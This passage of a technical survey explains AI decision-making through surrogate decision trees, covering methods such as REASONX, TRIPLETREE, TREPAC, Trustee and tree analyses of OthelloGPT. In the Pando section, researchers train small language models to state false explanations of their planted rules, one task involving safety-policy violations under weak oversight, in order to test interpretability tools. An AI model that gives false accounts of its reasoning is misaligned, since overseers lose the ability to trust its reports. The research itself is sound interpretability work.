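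In that example the tree was the model itself. When the tree is a surrogate, REASONX can test a contrastive rule by drawing 10,000 points from the region the rule describes and checking the black box's output on them. This test is the third check from the cart-pole example, applied to a region instead of a single state. For one rule about a boosted-tree model, the model gave the expected output on 99.8% of the points. The points are spread evenly over the region and ignore relationships between features, so the figure may differ for real people.

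State and colleagues compared REASONX with two established methods on 100 people from the census data, using surrogate trees three tests deep:

- **DiCE** searches for changed inputs with a different output. Its nearest changes were at an average distance of 0.82 to 1.04, compared with 0.065 for REASONX. But REASONX measures the distance to the tree's border, which may be closer than the black box's, so a short distance is an advantage only if the change also flips the black box.
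- **Anchors** searches for a short rule that nearly always preserves the black box's output. Its rules were right 89% to 93% of the time, compared with 96% to 98% for REASONX. But Anchors gave everyone a rule, while REASONX gave none to between 19% and 30% of people, whose cases the tree didn't classify correctly or confidently enough. Leaving out hard cases raises the average.

A local tree is often more faithful than a global one, but it can fail to produce a contrastive rule. On a German credit dataset, local trees had a fidelity of 95% and a global tree 77%, yet the local trees produced a contrastive rule for only 65% of applicants. State and colleagues attribute this to the made-up neighbours sometimes all falling on one side of the model's decision boundary. Their local trees also held every categorical feature fixed, so no contrastive rule could involve changing one. They leave user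 studies to future work.

### Reasons that lie in the future

Many actions make sense only because of what they make possible later. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) collected 240 explanations from 30 people who watched agents play StarCraft II, a strategy video game. They often explained an action by a later one it would enable, such as building barracks in order to train soldiers. An ordinary trace can't give this kind of explanation, because its tests concern only the current state.

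The paper's method has three parts. A surrogate tree with no more leaves than actions supplies the tests that lead to the current action. A causal graph, which the researchers drew by hand, shows which quantities each action affects and how these lead to reward. A recurrent network predicts the later action, which the title calls "distal". The explanation keeps only the tests whose features lie on the causal chain from the action to the reward, then adds the later action and the goal. For example, it might say that the agent is training a marine instead of building barracks because it has fewer than 18 units, because a marine enables an attack, and because the goal is to destroy enemy units and buildings.

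An earlier method by Prashan Madumal and others used the causal graph without a surrogate tree. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* objects that its explanations justify an action without showing what led the agent to take it. Adding a tree addresses this, but filtering the tree's tests through the graph partly reintroduces the problem. If an agent reacts to something that has no bearing on its goal, the filter removes the test for it, which is the test an auditor would most want to see.

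The small tree predicted the StarCraft II agent's next action 97.4% of the time, compared with 94.7% for the best version of the earlier method. On a spacecraft-landing task, its accuracy was 72.8%, so more than a quarter of its traces would fail the first check. Growing the tree until every leaf was pure left its accuracy on the landing task almost unchanged and lowered its accuracy on StarCraft II to 86.0%.

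In a second study, 90 people watched agents in three tasks built with StarCraft II, received explanations, and then answered questions about new situations. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Task | No explanation | Causal graph | Tree, causal graph and later action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting an enemy | 38% | 50% or 53% (the paper gives both) | 60% |
| Rescuing a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
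| Building together with the agent | 46% | 50% | 81% |

The full method significantly beat no explanation in every task, but it significantly beat the causal graph only in the third. In that task, people chose their own next action instead of predicting the agent's. The largest gain is therefore stronger evidence that the explanations help people work with an agent than that they help people understand it. The study also can't separate the effect of the tree from that of mentioning the later action.

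Bewley and Lawry (2020), in *TRIPLETREE*, put more of the agent's situation into the tree itself. Each leaf predicts the agent's action, the value of the state (here with later rewards counting for less), and how the state will change in the next step. The score for a split is

$$Q = \theta_A \frac{Q_A}{I_A} + \theta_V \frac{Q_V}{I_V} + \theta_D \frac{Q_D}{I_D},$$

where $Q_A$, $Q_V$ and $Q_D$ are the drops in impurity for action, value and change of state, each divided by the impurity $I$ at the root. The weights $\theta$ set how much each one matters. Each leaf also records how often the agent moves from it to each other leaf.

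Bewley and Lawry demonstrate this with a simulated car on a straight road. According to one tree, the car accelerates to the right because its position is between 1.1 and 1.32 and its speed is between 0.021 and 0.045. A speed of at least 0.045 would reverse this. The tree can also explain a change over time, such as the car switching to accelerating left because its position had reached 1.48. Similar statements explain why the expected reward is high or low.

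Using leaves to improve one of the three predictions means fewer are available to improve the others. With equal weights, the trees predicted the car's actions less well than trees of the same size built only to predict actions. The difference appeared mainly at around 50 to 100 leaves and nearly disappeared as the trees grew.

On a spacecraft-landing task, Bewley and Lawry used a tree with 450 leaves and joined its predicted movements into whole flight paths. In these paths, the craft took a wider route when it approached from the right, and sometimes missed the landing zone. Some of the paths may never have occurred in the data, so confirming them requires running the agent.

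### Trees of future actions

With a simulator, a builder can also let the agent play on from the current state and summarise what happens. The result is also a tree, but its nodes hold future actions instead of tests on features. It is better for showing what the agent will do next, and after that, than for showing which features led to the current action.

In *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies*, Mern, Krishnan and colleagues (2022) start many copies of a simulation in the current state and apply the agent's chosen action in each. They group the resulting states by the action the agent would take next, then repeat the process for each group. To keep the tree small, they merge a rare action into a more common branch when, by the agent's estimates, this would lower the expected reward only slightly. Each node shows how likely the agent is to reach it, the expected reward, and examples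 of the states that lead there.

Their main example is a network that decides the order in which cities start vaccinating during an epidemic. The tree made it easy to see that the network favoured cities where more people could still catch the disease, rather than starting with the most heavily infected ones. This order gave the vaccine time to work.

Restricting the network to actions in the tree lowered its score by 1.6%, while a linear LIME surrogate scored 23.0% lower than the network. This comparison favors the tree, because the network still chose every action. The small loss shows that the tree left out few important actions, but it doesn't show that the tree could plan the vaccinations by itself. In a separate grid game, the tree matched the agent's score when every move went as intended, but scored 4.4% lower when 10% of moves did not and 8.0% lower when 30% did not.

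*SPOTting the Future* (Gozlan and Goldman, 2026) uses a similar tree to advise a human operator who can overrule the agent. Its system, SPOT, is unrelated to the tree-optimisation method of the same name by Xiong and colleagues. At each node, SPOT draws 100 actions from the agent's probabilities, merges identical ones and simulates the results, down to a depth of three. It then compares the most frequently drawn path with the main alternative on signals such as reward and queue length, and advises the operator to trust the agent, watch it or intervene.

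Drawing actions at random can misidentify the agent's choice. If the agent always takes its most probable action, and its top two actions have probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48, the less probable one is drawn more often in about a third of 100-draw samples. Reading the probabilities directly would avoid this error.

Gozlan and Goldman tested SPOT on a simulated traffic light, with a car blocking one lane beyond the range of the sensors. Shortly after the blockage began, SPOT recommended that the operator switch to a different signal phase, although the agent's inputs looked normal. SHAP, a method that divides the credit for one output among the input features, did not indicate a problem. But SPOT could predict the effects only because the simulator included the blocking car. At a real junction, someone would have to know about the blockage and add it to the simulation. A depth of three also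 covers only 15 seconds of traffic. The example shows how such advice might look, and Gozlan and Goldman plan user studies to find out whether it helps.

### Turning a trace into prose

A list of thresholds is hard to read for someone who doesn't know the features. In *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 rewrite tree paths as ordinary sentences. They fitted a tree to an agent's recorded behaviour, extracted the path for one decision and put it into a prompt with a description of the task and some worked examples. The agents were a medic and an engineer searching a simulated building for victims.

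In one study, 32 participants preferred GPT-4's explanations to those made by inserting the same path into a fixed template, but did not prefer a human expert's explanations to GPT-4's. Five other people could also ask follow-up questions, which they mostly found helpful when the agent behaved oddly and unnecessary when it did what they expected.

These studies measured which explanations people found helpful, but people can find a wrong explanation helpful. Zhang and colleagues therefore also counted false statements and unfounded assumptions in 30 explanations. GPT-4 made fewer of both when it had the path than when it had five examples of the agent's behaviour or no behavioural information. The counts are too small and too old to be much evidence about current language models.

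A more lasting problem is that fluent explanations tend to include reasons that aren't in the trace. In one example, the medic moved towards an unexplored room, and GPT-4 added that the medic was "prioritizing exploration of unknown areas". This was probably true, since Zhang and colleagues had built a version of the agents that explored every room before rescuing anyone. But one path can't establish a general priority. GPT-4 could have written the same sentence about an agent that always moves east, if the unexplored room was in that direction.

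The prompt also encouraged a doubtful inference by stating that information missing from the path might not matter to the agent. When a user asked why the medic had ignored a victim in another room, GPT-4 suggested a possible flaw in the medic's decision-making. But the tree might have been too small to include a test for that victim. Zhang and colleagues write only that the agent "may" have reasoned with the rules in the path.

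A better language model can't recover information that the path lacks, so the safeguards have to come from outside the model. The system can print the trace beside the prose so that readers can see which reasons match a test in the trace. For a follow-up question such as "what if there had been no victim?", the system can run the agent on the changed state and report the resulting action, instead of having the language model predict the answer.

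### Tracing inside the network

All these explanations treat the agent as a black box. *Neural Networks Decoded* (Diallo, Belle and Patras, 2024) introduces TRACER, which looks inside the network instead. Unlike CW-Net, TRACER leaves the network unmodified. It replaces some input features with a neutral baseline value, runs the network again, and records how the output and the activity of every layer change.

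TRACER then scores how similar the layers' activity is, from 0 to 1. If neighbouring layers score almost 1, it merges them into a single node. The nodes and their links form a map of the main stages of the computation, which Diallo and colleagues call a causal map. Changing the inputs is an experiment on the network, but the merging relies on similarity, which is weaker evidence because two layers can have very similar activity overall and still differ in a small part that decides the output.

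The map shows where in the network a feature has its effect, while a decision trace gives a threshold that a person can apply by hand. TRACER also needs access to the network's internal activity.

For a single output, Diallo and colleagues define an explanation as a smallest set of input features that still produces the same output when all the others are masked. This closely resembles the sufficient reason for a tree's action, except that the test runs on the network itself, so errors in a surrogate can't affect it. Choosing a neutral value for the masked features is difficult. In the pole-balancing task, setting the angle to zero gives the controller the reading for a perfectly upright pole instead of removing the information about the angle.

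## Applying the method to language models

Every tree so far has tested named quantities, such as income or the angle of a pole. A language model's input is text, which doesn't come with such quantities. Individual words are poor substitutes because their meaning depends on context. For example, the test "contains the word 'refund'" is true of both "I want a refund" and "I don't want a refund". Whoever builds the tree therefore has to choose the features first, and the tree can describe the model only in terms of them.

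### Where the features can come from

The simplest input is a sentence with blanks, such as "The applicant is [age], works as a [job] and wants to borrow [amount]". The blanks are the tree's features, and the builder can fill them in and query the model as often as needed. But the tree then covers only sentences of that form, so it can't show whether a different wording would change the model's answer.

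For ordinary text, the builder can measure properties of the writing. Hemenway and Wolfe (2026), in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, calculated 61 features of school essays, such as sentence length and variety of vocabulary, and used them to copy six essay-scoring models based on the language model DeBERTa. The copies were random forests rather than single trees, and they reached an R² of 0.81 to 0.95 on held-out essays.

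The features also limit what such a copy can reveal. Three of the six models scored conventions, such as grammar and punctuation. In the copies of those models, features that matched the marking guide for conventions accounted for only 12% to 18% of total importance. The models may base their scores on the wrong things, or the features may measure grammar badly, since the only grammar check covers a few patterns of subject-verb agreement.

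Another option is to have people or another model rate each text. Li (2025) asked 34 language models to choose between pairs of answers that people had already rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Li then fitted trees three tests deep to the choices, using the differences in ratings as features. The trees for GPT-4o's choices and for people's choices both began with helpfulness, while the tree for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B began with verbosity.

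A test for overall helpfulness explains little, because judging helpfulness is almost the same as choosing between the answers. The ratings also leave out the order of the answers, so no tree built from them could include it. Li showed each pair in both orders and kept only the choices that stayed the same. For 13 of the 34 models, fewer than half of the choices stayed the same, so order clearly affected those models' choices.

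A language model can also supply features by answering yes-or-no questions about a text. In *ACT* (2025), every test in the tree is such a question. *GPTree* (2024) notes that the number of possible questions is unlimited, so an algorithm can't try them all as it can with thresholds. *GPTree* therefore asks a language model for up to three candidates per input feature. Both methods build trees for datasets, but a surrogate could use the same tests. The drawback is that a second black box answers the questions. If it often mistakes sarcasm for praise, a test such as "Is the customer satisfied?" won't mean what the reader thinks.

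With access to the network, the builder can use the network's internal units as features. A sparse autoencoder, for example, breaks a layer's activity into thousands of units, each ideally responding to one concept. A tree that tests these units refers to the network's own computation, but people need names for the units to understand it. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) examined units that were good at predicting the answers to various tasks. Some had automatically generated labels that were wrong, and others seemed unrelated to the task.

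### TREPAC and its guarantee

*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues, 2024) studies gender bias in two versions each of BERT and RoBERTa, language models from 2018 and 2019 that fill in missing words. Each model was given sentences of the form "[missing word] was born [period] in [place] and is a [occupation]", and the output was whether it filled the gap with "she" or "he". Five periods, nine places and eight occupations give 22 yes-or-no features and 360 possible sentences.

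Their algorithm, TREPAC, draws random sentences, labels them with the model and grows a tree. Unlike TREPAN, it makes all its queries at the start. If the tree makes at most $k$ mistakes on a large enough sample, then

$$\Pr\left[\text{fidelity}(T) \ge 1 - \epsilon\right] \ge 1 - \delta .$$

Ozaki and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.2 and $\delta$ to 0.1, which gives at least 90% confidence that the tree agrees with the model on at least 80% of sentences. This guarantee is more useful than Bastani and colleagues' convergence theorem because it compares the tree with the black box itself.

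The argument is easiest to follow when the tree must match the model on every sampled sentence. A bad tree, meaning one that disagrees with the model on more than 20% of sentences, matches it on all $m$ random sentences with probability less than $0.8^m$. The algorithm chooses among many trees, so the probability that any bad tree passes this test is at most the number of trees times $0.8^m$. For trees with three internal nodes, Ozaki and colleagues put the number of trees at $3^{22}$, or about 31 billion, and their formula gives a sample size of 124 sentences. The probability that a bad tree passes is then about 3%, well below the permitted 10%.

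The required sample grows to 321 sentences for 18 internal nodes, and to 546 if the tree may make up to 15 mistakes. But only 360 sentences exist. Querying the model on all of them would take a few minutes and give the tree's exact fidelity without a theorem. Even in a larger domain, a held-out test needs far fewer sentences because it checks only the finished tree, not every tree the algorithm might have chosen. Eleven matching outputs on fresh sentences would give the same guarantee, since $0.8^{11}$ is below 0.1.

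The theorem also assumes that some tree of the permitted size copies the model exactly. The proof uses this assumption only to ensure that a good enough tree exists, so in practice the extracted tree only has to stay within its limit on mistakes. The trees needed 18 internal nodes to make no mistakes on the training sentences for all four models, and ten internal nodes to make at most five mistakes.

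Occupation mattered most in the extracted trees. The most frequent rule predicted "she" for nurses and had a frequency of 0.50. Rules that predicted "he" for industrialists, footballers and boxers had frequencies of 0.18, 0.16 and 0.12. These results agree with earlier research on the same models. The frequencies don't measure the strength of the bias, because a tree that outputs "he" by default needs no test for footballers, however strongly the model associates them with men.

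### Pando: models with a known rule

In an ordinary surrogate study, nobody knows which features the black box uses. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) solved this problem by choosing the decision rule before training the model. They generated random decision trees with depths of one to four and trained a small language model, Gemma-2-2B, to follow each one. Each input described ten named fields, and the model answered yes or no. The questions concerned buying a car, choosing a film, or violating a safety policy when oversight is weak.

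Zhong and colleagues also varied how the models explained their answers, training some to give the true rule as their reason, some to give a false rule based on entirely different fields, and some to give no reason. They trained 20 models for each combination of depth, topic and type of explanation, or 720 in total, and all of them matched their planted rule on more than 95% of validation inputs.

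To test an interpretability method, Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 ten random inputs, the small model's answers, and the method's output for those inputs. GPT-5.1 wrote a rule, and GPT-4.1 applied it to 90 other inputs. The table shows how often GPT-4.1's answers matched the small model's. Each figure is accurate to within about 2 points.

| Information besides the ten answers | No explanation trained | True explanation | False explanation |
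|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder units | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| Vote among trees that fit the ten answers | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

The model's own explanation was the most useful information when it was true, but worse than having no explanation when it was false. If a model will describe its rule when asked, a tool that examines its internals may seem successful in an evaluation without adding anything. Of these tools, only gradients and relevance patching helped consistently. Both estimate how much each field affects the answer.

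The method in the last row is the closest to a surrogate tree. It uses only many sampled trees that agree with the ten known answers, without a language model or access to the network. It did about as well as gradients, and with false explanations it almost equalled relevance patching. It has the advantage of assuming that the rule is a tree, which is true here but usually isn't known.

Deeper rules were much harder to recover. With no explanation training, relevance patching's score fell from 96.6% at depth one to 60.8% at depth four. Always giving the more common answer could score up to about 60%, so the depth-four score is little better than that. Yet the rules written with its help named many of the right fields, with an F1 for fields of 56.7%, compared with 34.0% for rules based on the ten answers alone. A tree of depth four has 15 internal nodes, and ten answers are far too few to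 locate that many thresholds. A surrogate builder can usually run thousands of queries, so these scores don't show a limit on surrogate trees.

The planted rule provides a known answer for checking explanations of the model's behaviour, but not of its internal workings. Zhong and colleagues don't claim that the trained networks store their rules as trees. The inputs also name every field, so the method doesn't have to find features in ordinary text.

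### A tree that takes over from a language model

Ceder, Freitag and Åkesson (2026), in *Teaching a Tree to Recover*, grew a tree while the language model was doing its job. The job was to supervise a simulated warehouse robot that sometimes gets stuck. Every two seconds, the supervisor receives a status report and chooses an action, such as planning a new route, waiting or calling a person. At first the language model, GPT-6 Luna, answers every report. The tree gradually takes over the familiar ones:

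1. The algorithm converts the report into 13 features with a few possible values each, such as whether the robot has been stopped for at least four seconds and whether a moving or fixed obstacle blocks the route.
2. If a trusted rule in the tree covers the report, the tree answers. Otherwise the language model does, and its answer becomes a new rule or counts as support for an existing one.
3. If the language model's answer contradicts an existing rule, the algorithm splits that rule on the first feature that differs between the two reports.
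4. A rule becomes trusted once the language model has confirmed it in two separate runs.

After each run, the simulator replays the robot's journey, leaving out one of the supervisor's interventions at a time. If at least ten of a rule's interventions were unnecessary or harmful and almost none were needed, the algorithm removes the rule and sends the cases it covered back to the language model. In all three training runs, this removed a rule that made the robot wait for any pedestrian on its route. The rule had looked successful because pedestrians usually move on, but most of them would have cleared the route even if the robot had not waited.

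Over 200 training layouts, calls to the language model fell from 1.8 to 0.1 per layout, and the tree answered 98% of reports. Ceder and colleagues then tested the finished trees without the language model on 20 new layouts in which the robot fails without a supervisor. The trees handled 18.3 correctly on average, the language model alone 16.3, and handwritten rules 18. On another 100 layouts, the trees averaged 94.7 and the handwritten rules scored 95.

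The tree answered 99% of reports in the first test, but this figure measures coverage rather than fidelity, since it counts every report the tree had a rule for, whether or not the language model would have given the same answer. Two confirmations are weak evidence that a rule agrees with the language model (TREPAN's purity test would require 59 matches in a row), and once a rule is trusted, the cases it covers are no longer sent to the language model. An auditor could measure fidelity by sending a random 5% of those cases to the language model as well.

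The tree's better score may reflect its speed rather than better decisions. Its answers took effect one control cycle after the report, while the language model's took about eight cycles, or 1.6 seconds. Ceder and colleagues write that the tree was not given the logic of the handwritten rules, but the comparison with those rules also needs care because the language model's prompt described the same failure tests and the tree's features used the same thresholds.

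Retiring rules makes the tree better at supervising the language model but worse at describing it. In an experiment that repeated the same layouts, the language model often gave the same answer after the algorithm retired a rule, and in two runs the retired rule returned to the tree.

### Models that disagree with themselves

Measuring fidelity to a language model raises a further problem, because the model may answer the same question differently each time. Niu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Staged Semantic Distillation*, measured this for a language model that played traders in a simulated stock market. They had the model repeat 1,998 of its buy-or-sell decisions 20 times each. When the model kept its original written analysis, a repeat matched the recorded decision 93.7% of the time. When it wrote a new analysis first, the figure fell to 78.6%.

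A tree with 79% fidelity to the recorded decisions would therefore match them as well as the second kind of repeat does. A tree may be able to do better. If a model outputs "buy" 90% of the time in some situation and "sell" the other 10%, two of its answers agree with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, but a tree that always outputs "buy" matches 90% of the model's answers. The builder should query the model several times on each test input and compare the tree with the most common answer. The tree's leaves can also give the share of each answer, since a single label would hide how much the model's answers vary.

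### Trees for units inside a network

The trees described so far predict a model's final output. Other researchers have fitted trees to single units inside a network, using features of the input to predict when each unit is active. This works best where the right features are obvious, as in a board game.

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. This one had learned to predict legal moves in the game Othello from only the list of moves so far. An earlier study, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, argued that the network works out the state of the board using many separate rules, each covering a small area.

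Singh and colleagues fitted a tree of depth four to each neuron. The features were the contents of each square, the latest move and the pieces it had flipped. In layer 5, the trees reached an R² above 0.7 for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or 45%. A typical rule was that the neuron is active when a move to a certain square is legal along a certain diagonal.

They also tested whether the rules mattered to the network's predictions. When they replaced well-described neurons with the outputs of their trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing the same neurons sharply reduced its accuracy. In a narrower test, they removed only the neurons whose trees matched one pattern that makes a move legal. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell by 0.062 on average when it was legal by that pattern, and by 0.031 when it was legal by a different one. It fell below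 1% of its original value in only 7.7% of the matching cases, so other parts of the network must also help to recognise the pattern.

A single neuron may respond to several unrelated things, so no short rule can describe it. In *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) therefore split the computation in each layer of a transformer that plays on a 6 × 6 board into sparse units, then fitted trees to those units. In the first layer, 58.1% of the units had a tree with an F1 above 0.99. The share fell steadily to 1.8% in the sixth and last layer. Singh and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with the most readable neurons in later layers, but the two studies used different networks, units and measures.

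The F1 scores may also overstate how well the trees perform on ordinary text, because Zhang collected equal numbers of examples in which each unit was active and inactive. Suppose a unit is active at 1% of positions, and its tree correctly identifies all of them but also wrongly predicts activity at 1% of the rest. The tree's F1 would be 0.995 on a balanced sample but 0.67 on ordinary text, where about half of its predictions of activity would be wrong.

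Zhang also compared single trees with random forests that used the same features. A single tree was enough for more than 70% of the units. For 13% to 20%, the list of features lacked suitable ones, so a larger tree wouldn't help. These gaps remained even though Zhang had supplied about 700 features and Othello has simple, known rules. Nobody has a comparable list of features for ordinary language.

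Even a perfect match can leave a unit's role unclear. One of Zhang's units was active exactly when nobody had yet played on square 16, and Zhang calls such units sequence trackers. But in Othello, that square is empty until someone plays there and never becomes empty again, so a unit that detects whether the square is empty would be active at exactly the same times.

### Trees that a language model writes

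In *Oh LLM, I'm Asking Thee, Please Give Me a Decision Tree* (2024) and *Zero-Shot Decision Tree Construction via Large Language Models* (2025), a language model writes a decision tree for a task, such as predicting diabetes, without any training examples. The aim is to give people with little data a useful classifier, not to explain the language model.

*From Prompts to Trees* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model's knowledge with a few labelled examples. The language model proposes tests such as "age is at least 20" and gives each a confidence rating. An ordinary algorithm arranges the tests into a tree by Gini impurity, starting with those rated highest. The language model then reviews each path and can change the output of the leaf at its end.

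Qiu and colleagues describe this as distilling the language model's knowledge into a tree, but they judge the tree by its accuracy against the true labels. High accuracy shows that the tree describes the data well, but not how the language model would classify the same patients if asked about them one at a time, since the tests a model writes down may differ from the ones that best predict its answers. Zhong and colleagues' models with false explanations are an extreme case of this difference.

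## Finding faults in a model by reading its tree

Researchers have read surrogate trees to look for faults in models that predict diabetes, estimate students' grades and detect attacks on computer networks. An odd test in a tree may reflect a fault in the black box, a sensible rule that the reader doesn't yet understand, or an accident of how the algorithm grew the tree. Only further checks can show which, and the published studies vary a good deal in how much checking they include.

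### Diagnoses that lowered the predicted risk of diabetes

Bastani and colleagues trained a random forest to predict which of a healthcare provider's patients had a high risk of type 2 diabetes, using 384 features that included diagnoses, prescriptions and age. They then used their sampling algorithm to extract a tree with 31 nodes. For patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree tested for a series of unrelated diagnoses, starting with a fungal nail infection. It labeled patients with any of these diagnoses "low risk" and the rest "high risk".

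The forest and the patient records both showed the effect, and it was statistically significant, so the subtree was not an accident of extraction. A physician said that these diagnoses have no known connection with diabetes, but suggested an explanation. Patients with these diagnoses have probably seen a doctor in the past year, who may have advised them on lowering their risk of diabetes. People who hadn't seen a doctor might not know they were at risk.

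Bastani and colleagues then checked this in the data. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, those with no previous visits had a significantly higher risk of diabetes than those with one. If a visit were only a sign of poor health, the patients with a previous visit should have had the higher risk. A forest trained on 402 patients of another provider produced a similar subtree, starting with chest pain instead.

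The forest had therefore learned a real pattern in the records, but acting on its output could do harm. A clinic that used it to decide who needs preventive care might withdraw that care from people whose risk was low because they were receiving it. Bastani and colleagues don't report fixing the model.

A ranking of features by overall influence would have missed the problem, because the effect exists only in one group. Abdominal pain had a correlation of +0.008 with high risk across all patients, but −0.098 among those over 50 with high cholesterol. None of the features in the subtree was among the forest's 40 most influential.

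The forest was a poor model, though. Its F1 score was 0.24, and labelling every patient high-risk would have scored about 0.21, because only 11.8% of them had diabetes. The example shows how to find a misleading pattern, but a hospital would have had little reason to deploy this forest.

Comparing the two providers' trees also showed that their doctors recorded the same condition differently. At the first provider, 30% of patients had the code for unspecified high cholesterol and 2% had the code for a mixed type. At the second, the figures were 18% and 19%. A model that relied on one of these codes could fail if it were used at the other provider.

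### Whether readers draw the right conclusions

Bastani and colleagues recruited 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning to test whether people could use the diabetes tree. The students answered five questions about the tree and five matching questions about a rule list, a chain of if-then rules in which each rule applies only if none of the earlier ones does. They answered significantly more accurately with the tree, although it was much larger than the rule list.

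The clearest difference came on a question about conditional structure. Among students, 65% worked out that only the first three lines of the rule list mattered for patients taking arthritis medication, while 91% answered the matching question about the tree correctly. In a tree, the rules for a group of patients are together below one node, whereas a reader of a rule list has to keep track of every earlier rule.

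A correct reading of the tree could still be wrong about the forest, so Bastani and colleagues also checked the answers against the forest itself. For example, to find out whether quitting smoking would lower a group's predicted risk, they generated patients from that group and compared the forest's outputs before and after changing "smoker" to "no". They could check four of the five questions this way. The answers read correctly from the tree matched the forest's on all four, and those read correctly from the rule list matched on three. A difference of one question is weak evidence that trees are more faithful than rule lists, but the procedure is worth copying.

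Bastani and colleagues did the same for the pole-balancing controller, and every answer matched. Two of the questions were about symmetry. The cart's position on the track shouldn't affect which way to push, but it did, probably because the simulation always starts in nearly the same place, so position and speed rise and fall together and the controller can use either. If so, the controller should do worse from a different starting position. This would be easy to test, but they don't report trying it.

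### Gender and predicted grades

In the earlier version of their work, Bastani and colleagues trained random forests to predict students' grades, with gender among the features. They used ten random splits of the data and extracted a tree from each forest. Grades in other classes and past failures came first in the trees. Gender appeared in seven of the ten, at the fourth or fifth level. To measure its effect in the forest itself, they compared the average predictions for male and female students:

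$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid \text{male}] - \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid \text{female}].$$

Grades went up to 20 points. The gap averaged 0.49 points (range 0.31 to 0.70) in the seven forests whose trees included gender, and 0.25 points (range 0.11 to 0.32) in the other three.

The trees also showed where the gap was largest. In one tree, 39.1% of students reached the gender test, and the gap among them was 0.77 points. This group accounted for 0.30 points (0.391 × 0.77), or about two thirds, of that forest's overall gap of 0.45. In five of the seven trees, the affected students had low grades in another class. Bastani and colleagues suggested training a separate model for such a group but did not try it.

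The paper describes $\Delta$ as the effect of changing the gender label, but it also includes every other difference between the two groups. If male students in the data had fewer past failures, the forest would predict higher grades for them even if it ignored gender. A direct test would change only the gender in each student's record and compare the forest's two predictions.

### A leaked outcome, and a comparison of models

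Bastani and colleagues also tested whether a tree would expose a fault they had put in the model themselves. They trained forests to predict whether breast cancer would return within 24 months, and included the time until it returned as a feature. That feature reveals the answer, and a doctor wouldn't know it when making the prediction. They extracted ten trees, each with only seven nodes in total. The leaked feature appeared in all ten and was at the root of six. This fault was easy to find, since a leaked outcome is usually the most useful feature a model has. The remedy is to remove the feature and retrain.

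In another experiment, the researchers trained ten neural networks to identify the origin of wines. Five had an F1 score of at least 0.955, and the other five scored 0.741 or less. A test on "chlorides" near the top of the extracted tree was an almost perfect sign of a poor network, and none of the good networks' trees had one there. Retraining the networks without that feature would show whether it caused the failures, but the paper doesn't report doing this. The feature names also look doubtful, since the trees' thresholds for "alcohol" ran from 574 to 1,000, which can't be percentages.

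### How Trustee chooses a tree

Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, built a tool for finding such faults. Trustee extracts a tree from any model that can label inputs, and produces a report to help an expert inspect it. Unlike TREPAN, it doesn't make up new inputs. With the suggested settings, it works as follows:

1. Label the training data with the black box.
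2. Draw a random 30% of the labelled data, fit a CART tree to part of it, and test the tree on the rest.
3. Add an extra copy of each input that the tree got wrong, so that later trees are more likely to learn from it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 fifty times, and keep the tree with the highest fidelity.
5. Prune this tree to the $k$ branches that classify the most inputs, where $k$ is usually 10.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 ten times, and output the tree that agrees best with the other nine.

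For the last step, Trustee calculates the average agreement of each tree $T_i$ with the other $S - 1$ trees:

$$a_i = \frac{1}{S-1} \sum_{j \ne i} \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \mathbb{1}[T_i(x) = T_j(x)].$$

Suppose we have three trees, A, B and C. A and B agree on 97% of inputs, A and C on 96%, and B and C on 90%. Tree A has the highest average agreement, 96.5%, so Trustee outputs A. This protects the user from getting an unusual tree. In 50 runs without this step, most trees agreed well with the others, but a few had an average agreement of only about 80%. But agreement is measured only on the trees' outputs, so the tests inside the chosen tree may still vary between runs.

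Pruning by the number of inputs keeps the rules that cover most decisions, but it can remove a rule for a rare case. Jacobs and colleagues avoided this in one study by balancing the data first, so that each kind of attack made up about 7% of the inputs.

An expert has to diagnose the model's faults, using three kinds of evidence in the trust report. A drawing of the pruned tree shows each test and how many inputs follow each branch. If very few features decide nearly everything, the model may have learned a shortcut, meaning a pattern that predicts the label only in this dataset. The report also shows what happens when the most important features are removed and the model is retrained. If accuracy hardly changes, the data may be full of spurious correlations that can replace one another. Finally, the report plots the values of the main features so that the expert can judge whether they look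 like real traffic.

### What Trustee found in published models

A published neural network took 784 bytes from each session and distinguished VPN traffic, which is sent through an encrypted private connection, from other traffic with almost perfect accuracy. Trustee's tree had three tests, on bytes 43, 47 and 49, and matched the network on every test case. These bytes have nothing to do with VPN use, but they separated the two classes because of how the data had been recorded. All the non-VPN recordings began with an extra header that about 90% of the VPN recordings lacked. The header shifted the later bytes, so byte 49 held part of a machine's hardware address in recordings with the header and a protocol number in those without it.

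Jacobs and colleagues then altered bytes in the test data and ran the network again.

| Bytes altered | Network's average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

If the network had used the tree's rules, changing the three bytes would have made it misclassify every VPN session, but its accuracy didn't change. Altering more of the early bytes did steadily reduce accuracy, which supports the broader suspicion that the network relied on irrelevant header data. However, randomly altered headers are unlike anything in the training data, and that alone could reduce accuracy.

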